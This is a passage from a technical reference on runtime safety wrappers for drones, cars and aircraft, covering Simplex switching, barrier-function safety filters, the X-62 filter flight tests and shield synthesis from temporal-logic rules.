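Desai and colleagues tested the design on a surveillance drone among known, fixed obstacles, without wind. The unproved controller in the timed test came from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and was not a neural network. A lap through four waypoints took 10 seconds on average with this controller alone, but the drone could hit obstacles. The lap took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with the wrapper.

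In a longer test, the wrapped drone flew between random points for 104 simulated hours, covering about 1,505 km. The unproved part of the software was in control more than 96% of the time. A fallback took over and prevented a likely failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In all 34 crashes, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the fallback program did not get processor time soon enough.

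That is about one crash every three hours, at an average speed of only 4 m/s. Counting the crashes separately from the saves, 34 of 143 necessary handovers, or 24%, came too late. The proof guarantees that the drone stays safe if each program runs at least once per period. The test software didn't meet this condition because it used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which can delay a program when the processor is busy, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet deadlines, would prevent such crashes, but they left that for later work.

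A longer check period would allow more delay, but only if the delay has a known upper limit. It would also reduce the usable airspace. With 0.15 seconds between checks, the example drone would have to hand over at 41.8 m.

### Keeping the fallback on time

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address the timing problem in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. The neural network runs on Linux in one machine. The monitor and the fallback run in the other, on a real-time operating system with its own processor core. Only this second machine can access the sensors and the motor.

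The test device was a pendulum that has to be balanced upright on a rotating arm. Every 4 milliseconds, a single task reads the sensors, computes the fallback's command, collects the network's latest command and sends one of the two to the motor. Because the fallback's command is ready in every cycle, a handover doesn't have to wait for another program to start. The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's output is late.

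In 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest reply arrived just 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. A late reply would have been harmless because it would have triggered the fallback. Safety depends on the monitor's own timing, and each of its steps took less than 0.004 milliseconds. These are measured maxima, and 10,000 cycles of the pendulum last only 40 seconds, so longer times could still occur.

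The pendulum's monitor checks only the present state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe region was cautious, and they report that the omission never caused a problem in their experiments. In their other test, on a wheeled rover, the monitor and fallback ran on a reduced version of Linux rather than the pendulum's real-time operating system.

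### Rapid switching

A safe rule for returning control to the network can still produce a poor flight, with control switching back and forth between the network and the fallback. Suppose the example drone hands over 38.3 m from the boundary, the fallback starts 0.1 seconds later, and the motors take another 0.2 seconds to respond. The drone then starts braking at 33.8 m. With the largest inner region, the network regains control 20 m from the boundary, when the drone has slowed to about 9.4 m/s. If the network's target speed is still 15 m/s, the drone accelerates, fails the next check and returns to the fallback.

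Ignoring the time the drone takes to tilt, 0.1 seconds of full acceleration at this speed reduces its margin by 2.3 m, and the fallback must brake for almost 0.6 seconds to regain it. The drone would pitch forwards and backwards about every 0.7 seconds as it approaches the boundary. The safety proof still holds, but the motors wear and the drone makes little useful progress. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that switching can also destabilise a system even when each controller is stable by itself.

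Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that early Simplex systems avoided the problem by leaving the unproved controller disabled until a person switched it back on. On an autonomous drone, waiting for a person to do this usually ends the mission.

A common remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the return threshold well apart from the handover threshold. Phan and colleagues did this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the fallback takes over when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and the network gets control back only at 0.81 m or more. Crossing this 0.4 m gap takes at least half a second, or five control steps. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves more generally that a hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time between switches. Nesti and colleagues use an index that is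 0 when their pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe region. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control at 0.1.

Hysteresis works only if the fallback can reach the inner region. In the example, braking alone brings the drone to a hover about 11 m from the boundary. If the return threshold were 45 m, the drone would stay at 11 m until its battery ran low. SOTER therefore requires a fallback that eventually reaches the inner region. In fallback mode, Phan's rover first brakes, then turns to a random safe heading and drives until the return condition holds.

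Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback keeps control. In Jäger and colleagues' formula, the network flies only if its command leads to a safe state and the dwell time has passed since the last handover. With a dwell time of four seconds, the example drone would come to a complete stop before the network could fly again. A network that always heads for the zone would still head for it, but the handovers would be at least four seconds apart.

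The dwell time, the minimum number of steps a controller must stay active, must apply only to the fallback. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes a filter that applies a dwell time to every controller, which prevents the state from growing without limit. A geofence wrapper can't use this filter unchanged, because it would also stop the fallback from taking over from the network in time.

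Phan and colleagues also propose simulating the network for some time ahead and returning control to it only if the simulation shows no further handover. This uses the network's weights, but safety doesn't depend on the prediction, because if it is wrong, the normal check switches back to the fallback controller.

### Retraining the network after a handover

None of these remedies changes the network, so it may repeat its mistake on the next approach. The Neural Simplex Architecture (Phan et al., 2020) uses the handover to retrain the network. While the fallback is in control, the network continues to compute commands, but they are not sent to the motors. A simulation of one time step determines where each command would have led, and the training algorithm scores the command and then updates the network's weights. On the rover, a command that would have triggered a handover scores −20,000,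 one that would have reached the target scores 10,000, and any other command receives a penalty proportional to the remaining distance.

The rover made 10,000 simulated runs through a fixed field of twelve obstacles. A handover occurred in 456 of them, and the fallback controlled the rover for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one update. Phan and colleagues ran the network without the wrapper from the same 1,000 starting points before and after these updates. Runs with a command that would have triggered a handover fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which suggests that the updates were useful because they came from situations the network handled badly.

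The penalty was essential. In a separate test with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on data in which the fallback's command replaced any command from which the fallback could not recover. These networks later chose an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands never did. A network trained behind a wrapper can therefore come to depend on it if the training data omits the network's mistakes.

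Retraining in flight has drawbacks that these results don't measure. As with any retraining, the safety proof still holds, but earlier test flights lose their value as evidence. Training in flight also uses computing time that the monitor and the fallback need. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the cooperation between learned and checked components from control to perception, the software that interprets sensor data.

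### Checking the fallback's plan in flight

SOTER and Neural Simplex both need a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. Proving safety is easy for a drone that can brake and hover, but hard for a group of aircraft that have to avoid each other. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their fallback can be any planner, even a faulty one, because the decision module checks each plan during operation.

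In one cycle, the example drone's network might propose to hold 15 m/s. The planner makes this the first command and adds later ones, such as braking and then hovering. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the drone stays outside the zone throughout and can then repeat the last command forever without entering it. If the sequence passes, the decision module sends the first command to the motors and stores the rest. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the plan it already has, which passed the same check in an earlier cycle.

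The proof is short. The drone starts with a safe plan, such as staying where it is, and the decision module replaces a stored plan only with another safe one. So the drone always has a safe plan, whatever the network and the planner do. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the network keeps full control if three conditions hold: a safe plan still exists after each of its commands, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

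They tested the design on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The planner used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, whose advice covers only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot limit for a near collision. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while adding the decision module let them pass at 1,600 feet with much smaller detours. Fifteen aircraft crossed the circle with a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet.

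But the check has to be fast. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a computer simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, the speed falls to less than four times real time. It can then simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. Checking longer plans would need faster code or several processors. For seven simple robots, the check took only about 2 milliseconds, even with disturbances included.

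Stored plans would also have helped with SOTER's late fallback, since a safe command is already available when a planner doesn't run on time. The decision module must still send that command on time. Because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands, it doesn't correct for wind, so the drone's range of possible positions grows with the length of the plan.

### When the model is wrong

All these checks use a model to predict motion. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured what happens when that model is too simple. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path. The decision module predicts where the current command will take the robot and checks whether at least one of two fallback controllers could recover from there. The researchers reversed the main controller's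 steering to provoke handovers.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, a lookahead of one 0.05-second step was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. With the same setting, the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A 15-step lookahead kept the real robot within 0.69 m in every set-up. A 10-step lookahead worked with either fallback alone, but when both were available, there were three violations when the decision module switched between them during a recovery.

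The researchers found the longer look-ahead's margin by experiment, so their proof doesn't cover it. With 12 steps, the wrapper also kept a neural controller within 0.41 m of its path on an urban track, though only in three runs. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within the 50 available.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, build a tolerance for such errors into the proof. They compute a tube of states around the path that the fallback would follow. Inside the tube, the fallback reduces the distance to that path at a guaranteed rate:

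distance after t seconds ≤ distance at handover · e^(−γt)

If γ is 1 per second, at most 37% of the distance remains after one second. Because the fallback keeps pulling the vehicle back towards the path, moderate disturbances and model errors can't push it out of the tube. The decision module also receives the remaining margin and can schedule the handover before the last safe moment. Berrueta and colleagues tested this on a full-size autonomous racing car, which repeatedly recovered from driving at the limit of its grip in the rain. Only the fallback needs an accurate model for the proof, and it can drive more gently than the main controller.

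A fallback that can recover from more states also restricts the network less. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a hand-designed fallback for a quadrotor with a learned one. The hand-designed fallback could recover from 60% of the tested states and the learned one from 84%. Close to the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. Several of the methods compared were safe in every trial, but those with smaller recoverable regions forced the quadrotor to cut short the loop it was supposed to fly.

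## Changing the command as little as possible

If the network accelerates only slightly too much near the boundary, a switching wrapper applies full braking. A safety filter instead sends the permitted command closest to the network's.

### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The filter starts from a barrier function, such as the one that gave the stopping condition. Suppose engineers count on only 4 m/s² of braking, as in the tailwind example. The margin is then

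h = d − v²/8

At 15 m/s the drone needs 28.1 m to stop, so at 40 m from the boundary it has a margin of 11.9 m.

The drone stays safe as long as h never falls below zero. In theory it would be enough to forbid any further decrease once h reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is impractical, because the rule would apply only exactly on the edge of the safe set. A filter instead uses a limit that applies everywhere in the safe set and tightens as the margin shrinks:

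rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

The designer chooses the constant α. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 12 m may shrink by at most 12 m/s, a margin of 1 m by at most 1 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. Even at the fastest permitted rate, 37% of the margin remains after each second, so a margin of 15 m becomes 5.5 m, then 2.0 m, then 0.7 m, and never becomes negative.

The next step turns this into a limit on the command. Let u be the drone's acceleration towards the zone, so that braking is negative. The distance d shrinks at v metres per second, and the term v²/8 grows at v · u/4. The margin therefore changes at −v − v · u/4, and for α = 1 the condition becomes

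u ≤ 4 · (h/v − 1)

For a drone flying at 15 m/s, the acceleration limit is +4.5 m/s² at 60 m from the boundary. The network can still speed the drone up there, and the filter would trim only commands above that limit, such as the full 5 m/s². At 43.1 m the limit is zero, so a command to hold 15 m/s is only just allowed. At 40 m the limit is −0.83 m/s², which requires gentle braking, and at 28.1 m it is −4 m/s², the maximum braking the engineers assumed.

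If the network keeps commanding 15 m/s, the filter begins to brake 43.1 m from the boundary. The braking reaches 2.4 m/s² after one second and peaks at about 3.7 m/s². After five seconds the drone is about 10 cm from the boundary and still approaching it, but more and more slowly. The filter makes the smallest change it can at each moment, but it starts 15 m earlier than a switching wrapper with the same assumptions, which would do nothing until 28.1 m and then brake at 4 m/s².

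The designer can change where the correction starts by choosing another α. With an α of 2 per second, the first correction comes at 35.6 m and the braking rises more abruptly. With an α of 0.5 per second, the first correction comes at 58.1 m.

### The nearest permitted command

When only one direction matters, the filter simply takes the smaller of two numbers, the network's acceleration and the limit. A real drone can also accelerate sideways, so the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

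choose u to minimise |u − network's command|², subject to the barrier condition for every zone and the limits of the motors

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under linear conditions. Computers solve small quadratic programs quickly and reliably. The barrier condition is linear in u as long as the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does in most common vehicle models.

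With one zone, the solution removes only the part of the command that breaks the condition. Suppose the drone is 40 m from the boundary and flying straight towards it at 15 m/s. The network commands 2 m/s² towards the zone and 3 m/s² to the left. The filter replaces the 2 m/s² towards the zone with 0.83 m/s² of braking and leaves the leftward 3 m/s² unchanged. The drone slows slightly and continues its turn, which a full-braking fallback would have cancelled.

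Each further zone adds another condition. On a chart of all possible horizontal accelerations, each condition is a straight line with the permitted commands on one side. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) simulates a drone among three obstacles, which together with four acceleration limits give up to seven lines. The nearest permitted command is either the original command, the point nearest to it on one of the lines, or a point where two lines cross. The program checks all of these candidates, of which there are at most 29.

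Rahmadiansah's barrier function contains only the distance to each obstacle, not the speed. A change in acceleration doesn't affect the distance immediately, so the simple condition wouldn't contain u. Engineers usually solve this by applying the condition twice, first to the distance and then to the result, which brings in the acceleration. They call this a high-order barrier function. It also limits the approach speed, but it doesn't account for how hard the drone can brake.

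In the simulation, the planned path led through the obstacles. A conventional controller without the filter followed it and broke the required clearance by 1.42 m. With the filter, the drone kept the clearance with 1 mm to spare. Its typical deviation from the path rose from 0.04 m to 0.75 m, and the filter changed the controller's command 41% of the time. Such small margins are typical of these filters, which let the vehicle go right up to the limit. Rahmadiansah warns that this leaves little room for sensing errors or delays.

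### When no command is permitted

Suppose the drone in the example can brake at only 3 m/s². At 28.1 m from the zone, the barrier condition requires u ≤ −4, but the motors can only deliver u ≥ −3. No value of u satisfies both, so the optimisation has no solution. Even at full braking, the drone needs 37.5 m to stop and ends up 9.4 m inside the zone.

Braking early doesn't keep the drone out either. If the filter starts braking at 43.1 m, it first requires more than 3 m/s² when the drone is 20.7 m away and still flying at 11.9 m/s. Stopping from there takes 23.7 m, so the drone ends up 3 m inside the zone.

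The mistake is in h, which requires harder braking than the drone can produce. With h = d − v²/6, the limit becomes u ≤ 3 · (h/v − 1), which is at least −3 whenever h is zero or more, so full braking is always permitted and the optimisation always has a solution. Hobbs and colleagues say that, in general, h must describe a set of states within which the vehicle's real motors can keep it. They call finding a large set of this kind the key challenge of the method.

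In Rahmadiansah's simulation, with acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s², the program found no permitted command in 352 of about 2,200 time steps. In those steps it sent the original controller's command, reduced only to meet the acceleration limit. The drone came 1.4 m inside the required clearance, which included a safety margin of only 0.45 m, so a real drone would have hit the obstacle. When the limit was 0.75 m/s², the program found a permitted command at every step.

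A filter therefore needs a better plan for cycles without a solution, and Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback controller ready. Engineers can also try to rule out such cycles before flight. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that identify the states of a linear model for which a solution exists. Their examples include an aircraft.

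### Delay, position error and gaps between checks

The numbers above assume an exact position and motors that respond immediately. A real filter has to subtract from h the same allowances that a switching wrapper makes. With 0.4 seconds of delay and 3 m of position error, the drone needs 45.5 m instead of 28.1 m at 15 m/s. The filter then starts correcting "hold 15 m/s" at 60.5 m. It can recover some of this distance by using the commands it has already sent to predict where the drone will be when the next one takes effect.

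The barrier condition also describes continuous motion, but the software checks it only at intervals. Suppose the drone hovers 1 cm from the boundary. Its speed is zero, so h isn't changing, and the condition permits any acceleration. If the network commands an acceleration of 5 m/s² toward the boundary for 0.1 seconds, the drone moves 2.5 cm and crosses the boundary before the next check. Many filters avoid this by requiring the predicted margin at the end of the interval to be at least a fixed fraction of the current margin.

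Another error can arise when the network outputs a desired velocity and a conventional controller converts it into motor commands, because the controller's response also affects how the drone moves. Standard filters treat the controller as a black box and change its output. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a filter that instead changes the desired value sent to the controller and includes the controller in its model of the aircraft.

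### Mixing the network's command with the fallback's

Singletary and colleagues use a filter that needs no optimisation. In each cycle, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the current state.
2. It computes the remaining margin h, which is the smallest distance to any limit along the simulated path. The path must also end in a known safe state, and if it comes closer to failing that requirement, h is the smaller margin.
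3. It converts the margin into a weight between 0 and 1, λ = e^(−βh). If h is negative, λ is 1.
4. It sends (1 − λ) · network's command + λ · fallback's command.

λ is almost zero far from the limits, where the network flies the drone, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the fallback has full control. The constant β determines how late the transition happens.

In the running example, the fallback brakes at 4 m/s², so the smallest distance along its path is d − v²/8, the same h as before. The table compares the three kinds of wrapper for a network that commands a constant speed, with β = 0.1 per metre. Each row assumes the drone is still flying at 15 m/s.

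| Distance | Margin h | Switching | Barrier condition, α = 1 | Mixing, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 31.9 m | 0 | 0 | −0.17 m/s² |
| 50 m | 21.9 m | 0 | 0 | −0.45 m/s² |
| 40 m | 11.9 m | 0 | −0.83 m/s² | −1.22 m/s² |
| 35 m | 6.9 m | 0 | −2.17 m/s² | −2.01 m/s² |
| 28.1 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

Mixing also changes commands that were already safe. If the network brakes at 5 m/s² at 35 m, the mixture brakes at only 4.5 m/s². If the network accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² there, the mixture halves that acceleration. The optimisation would have left both commands unchanged.

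However, mixing is easier to compute for complicated vehicles. To use a simulated margin in a barrier condition, the program has to compute how a small change in each state variable would shift the whole simulated path. This means tracking 64 extra numbers along the path for a model with eight variables, and 169 for a quadrotor model with 13. Mixing needs only the margin itself. The motors can also always carry out the mixed command, provided that both original commands are within the motors' limits and these limits have a simple shape, such as a range for each motor.

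Mixing can be proved safe because, at the edge of the safe set, the mixture is entirely the fallback's command, which keeps the vehicle inside the set. Like the barrier condition, the proof assumes an accurate model and continuous control. In earlier outdoor tests, Singletary and colleagues used such a filter to stop a quadrotor flying at more than 100 km/h without letting it cross a geofence.

### Test pilots against the filter

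The F-16 flights described at the start of this reference used the mixing filter. They took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. An AI pilot can fly the aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, but in these tests the filter supervised a human pilot. The fallback manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

In the altitude test, engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot had orders to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ quickly dropped and the aircraft responded normally.

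In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and the filter banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried to roll towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds. With λ close to 1, the filter cancelled most of these commands, and the jet held its course.

The hardest tests combined the geofence, the altitude floor and a limit of 4 g. In one of them, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it out of the zone. A level turn at that bank requires 1/cos 75° = 3.9 g, so avoiding the zone took the jet almost to its 4 g limit. In a second test, the pilot tried to break the limits several times in ten minutes.

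Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter enforced this limit simply by capping the commanded g-load, and the aircraft briefly overshot the command. The filter's model did not predict the overshoot because it represents the aircraft's response as a simple lag. It also represents the jet as a single point, with no wind and with the nose always pointing exactly in the direction of flight. Singletary and colleagues suggest an extra margin or a more detailed model of the response. A drone's wrapper needs the same correction, because even a small overshoot at a geofence is a violation.

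The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits when the pilot kept steering toward them. As it approached a limit, λ rose and the fallback steered it away. λ then fell, and the pilot steered toward the limit again. Making λ rise more sharply near the limit would reduce the oscillation but leave the pilot less control, so the team accepted the oscillation. The filter also began to act earlier than necessary above the floor.

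The flights are weaker evidence about neural networks than about human pilots, because a network can change its command completely from one cycle to the next, much faster than a pilot can move a stick. The lead author, Andrew Singletary, is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that sells safety filters, so tests by an independent team would strengthen the evidence.

### Keeping a car inside a polygon

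A car heading for the edge of its permitted area can often steer away instead of stopping. Yu and Scheidegger, whose distance calculation for polygons appeared earlier, built a filter that can change both the steering and the braking. It predicts the car's position 0.3 seconds ahead and intervenes if the predicted margin is less than 60% of the current one or less than a set minimum. To choose a correction, the filter simulates a small change in steering and, separately, full braking, and measures how much each changes the predicted margin. It then uses these measurements in a quadratic program that finds the smallest sufficient correction.

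Yu and Scheidegger use a simpler wrapper that can only brake. It simulates full braking for up to five seconds and intervenes if the car would end up more than half a metre outside the area. They point out that such a wrapper stops the car even when a slight turn would be enough.

The filter predicts only 0.3 seconds ahead. If the margin were distance alone, a car driving straight at the edge at 15 m/s would first fail the 60% test 11.3 m from the edge. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need 14.1 m to stop, so the filter would act too late unless the car could turn away. The margin must therefore also account for speed, as it does in one version of Yu and Scheidegger's method.

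Their optimisation can also break the barrier condition at a high penalty, so it always returns a command, even when no permitted one exists. The guarantee doesn't cover commands that break the condition, and a cautious designer would switch to a fallback whenever this happens. The tests used a driving simulator, so it is still unclear how well the filter would work with real tyres and sensors.

Yu and Scheidegger also train a small neural network to correct the equations that predict the car's motion. They designed the correction so that the steering and braking commands still enter the equations linearly, which keeps the optimisation simple. But because the prediction now depends on learned weights, engineers have to check the wrapper again if they retrain this network, though not if they retrain the one that drives the car.

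### Networks with the filter built in

A filter added after training can cause awkward behaviour, because the network never learned how the filter changes its commands. Two research groups instead made the filter the last layer of the network, so the training algorithm scores the corrected command.

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a last layer that works much like Rahmadiansah's list of candidates. The earlier layers propose a command. If it breaks a condition, the last layer computes a set of corrected commands, discards those that still break a condition, and outputs the one closest to the proposed command. This method needs no separate optimisation program. The network also learns how fast the margin may shrink in each situation, instead of using a constant α.

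One test of the built-in layer used a simulated point that had to reach a goal among three obstacles. With a separate filter, the point moved too cautiously to reach the goal at α = 0.1 but reached it at α = 10, and its score for deviating from the desired commands fell from 1,095 to 379. The built-in layer scored 226 on average, with a standard deviation of 95 over five training runs, and broke no conditions. A network trained only with penalties broke conditions in 2.7% of the test cases. The built-in layer was only slightly faster than the separate filter, taking 11.3 seconds for the whole test compared with 13.6. The built-in layer also kept a simulated fixed-wing aircraft out of several geofences.

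The guarantee holds for any weights in the earlier layers, but it assumes that engineers have supplied a valid barrier function and that a permitted command always exists. So the built-in layer doesn't solve the problem of the drone that can brake at only 3 m/s². If the learned rate is high, the layer doesn't correct commands until the vehicle is very close to the limit, where delays and gaps between checks do the most harm.

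*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layer for a simulated drone that flies through mazes using laser distance measurements. A planner divides the route into overlapping cells, and in each cell the permitted accelerations form an ellipse. The layer starts at the ellipse's centre and takes ten steps towards the network's proposal. Every step provably ends inside the ellipse, so the layer could stop after any step and still output a permitted command. More steps bring the command closer to the best permitted one, and the average error fell from about 1.4 m/s² after one step to 0.1 m/s² after ten.

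With the layer active, the drone never touched a wall, even before any training, when every flight without it hit one. But at that stage it never reached the goal either. Findeisen and colleagues then compared networks that had trained with the layer and without it, using 108 flights in narrow mazes for each case:

| Training examples | Trained with the layer, layer active | Same network, layer bypassed | Trained without it, layer added later | Trained without it, no layer |
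|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 goals, 0 wall contacts | 78 goals, 6 wall contacts | 60 goals, 0 wall contacts | 90 goals, 0 wall contacts |
| 20,000 | 90 goals, 0 wall contacts | 54 goals, 0 wall contacts | 102 goals, 0 wall contacts | 90 goals, 0 wall contacts |
| About 83,000 | 96 goals, 0 wall contacts | 72 goals, 0 wall contacts | 102 goals, 0 wall contacts | 102 goals, 0 wall contacts |

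Training with the layer helped when there was little data, but with more data, adding the layer afterwards worked slightly better. The second column also shows that the networks trained with the layer came to depend on it, since they reached far fewer goals without it. Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks had a similar weakness. A designer who builds in a filter should therefore make sure nothing can switch it off.

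In 72 further mazes, a drone flown by a network without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all 18 collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal. In some, the drone stopped before a bend and stayed there. The laser readings and the next waypoint no longer changed, so the network kept outputting the same acceleration, and the layer kept correcting it to zero.

The guarantee covers only motion without disturbances. When Findeisen and colleagues added a gust of wind, some flights left their cell even though every command was permitted. The network and its layer need little computing power. An earlier version fit into 36 KiB of program memory on a simple microcontroller, and computing one command took 22 microseconds on a laptop processor.

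### Choosing between a filter and a switch

Hobbs and colleagues tested a switching wrapper and a minimal-change filter on the same simulated vehicle, which accelerates towards an obstacle. Both kept it safe, but the switching wrapper jumped back and forth between full acceleration and full braking, while the filter reduced the acceleration smoothly and kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit.

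The filter's advantage is greatest when a vehicle must work close to a limit for a long time. Suppose the example drone is inspecting a fence along the no-fly zone at 15 m/s and drifts towards the boundary at an angle of 10 degrees. Only 2.6 m/s of its velocity is directed towards the zone. Without delay or position error, a filter with α = 1 would begin correcting the command 3.5 m from the boundary and remove only this component, so the drone would continue along the fence at 14.8 m/s. A fallback that brakes to a hover would interrupt the inspection each time the drone drifted too close.

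The filter is less useful if the network keeps flying straight at the zone. It holds the drone just outside the boundary, where an unexpected gust could push it across, and nothing makes the drone leave. Because a filter corrects only the present command, it can also guide a vehicle into a dead end. In Zhao and colleagues' work, a filter kept a separately trained network from hitting two obstacles, but the network got stuck between them. A fallback that moves the drone to a clear area lets the network start again from there. Phan and colleagues' rover did this by choosing a new heading.

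Switching to a fixed manoeuvre is also better when the network's output has become meaningless, for example after a software fault, because the permitted command closest to a random command is still partly random. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to test than an optimisation that can return a different command in every state. For a small drone that can hover and rarely flies near a zone, full braking is probably the better choice.

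If the mission requires flying along a boundary, a designer can combine the filter and the wrapper. The filter handles ordinary corrections, and the wrapper switches to the fallback if the optimisation finds no solution or takes too long, or if h falls below a small reserve. The reserve must be large enough for the fallback to still work after its own delay.

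## Computing the allowed actions from a logical rule

The wrappers described so far enforce rules about the drone's present state, such as its distance from a zone and its speed. Some rules also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a drone may need clearance before it enters a corridor, and its position and speed don't show whether the clearance has arrived. For such rules, engineers can use a shield, a wrapper that a program computes from a rule written in logic and a finite-state model of the vehicle. The program outputs a table of the actions allowed in each state.

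### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Engineers usually write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its building blocks are statements that are true or false at each time step, such as "the drone is in the zone". LTL combines them using "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), and adds operators that refer to time. G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". Three rules for a drone could be:

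- G ¬zone: the drone is never in the no-fly zone.
- ¬corridor W clearance: the drone stays out of the corridor until it has clearance.
- F destination: the drone reaches its destination at some point.

The W in the corridor rule stands for "weak until". The ordinary "until" operator would also require the clearance to arrive eventually, which the drone can't guarantee. With W, a drone that never gets clearance obeys the rule by staying out forever.

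LTL rules are built from true-or-false statements, so a program first has to convert distances and speeds into such statements. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by allowing rules to compare numbers, such as "if the distance is below 45 m, the commanded speed at the next step must be below 10 m/s". The program replaces each comparison with a true-or-false statement and adds a formula recording which combinations of true and false are possible, so that standard LTL tools can process the rule.

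### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The zone rule and the corridor rule are safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. A flight that breaks one of them does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. The destination rule is a liveness property, which requires that some good event eventually happens. No finite part of a flight can break it, because the drone might still arrive later.

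Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) determined which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it when necessary. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. For example, it can enforce the corridor rule by stopping the drone just before it enters the corridor without clearance. But it can't enforce the destination rule, because that rule is never already broken while the drone is wandering around, and stopping the drone would only prevent it from arriving.

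A monitor that can only stop things can't enforce every safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a survey by some of the method's inventors, gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. The deadline turns the destination rule into a safety property, because a violation can be detected after exactly 30 minutes. But the monitor can't enforce the rule by stopping the drone before it arrives, because the drone would then miss the deadline.

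A wrapper that can send its own commands could enforce the destination rule by flying the drone there itself, but it is hard to say when it should take over, because the network might have arrived on its own a little later. The wrapper could instead block only actions after which the drone could no longer arrive, such as a detour that would use too much of the battery. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that this guarantees arrival only under assumptions about the controller, for example that it occasionally tries every action the shield allows. Such a shield would not stop a network that has finished training and circles forever.

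### From the rule to a table

The method of Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, works as follows, here with the corridor rule as the example.

1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small set of states that records what the rule needs to remember. The corridor rule needs three: "waiting", "cleared" and "violated". Clearance moves the automaton from "waiting" to "cleared". Entering the corridor while it is still "waiting" moves it to "violated", where it stays.
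2. An engineer supplies a model of the vehicle with finitely many states. For each state and action, the model lists every state that could come next.
3. The program combines the two, so that each combined state contains a vehicle state and an automaton state, such as "20 m from the corridor, 10 m/s, waiting".
4. It treats the result as a game between two players. The drone chooses an action, and an opponent, called the environment, chooses everything the model leaves open, such as gusts and the arrival of the clearance. The drone wins if the automaton never reaches "violated".
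5. The program works backwards to find the states from which the drone can always win. It first marks all violated states as lost. Then it marks every state in which, whatever the drone does, the environment has a reply that leads to a lost state. It repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked states are the winning states, and they form the safe set.
6. For each winning state, the table allows an action if every possible result is another winning state.

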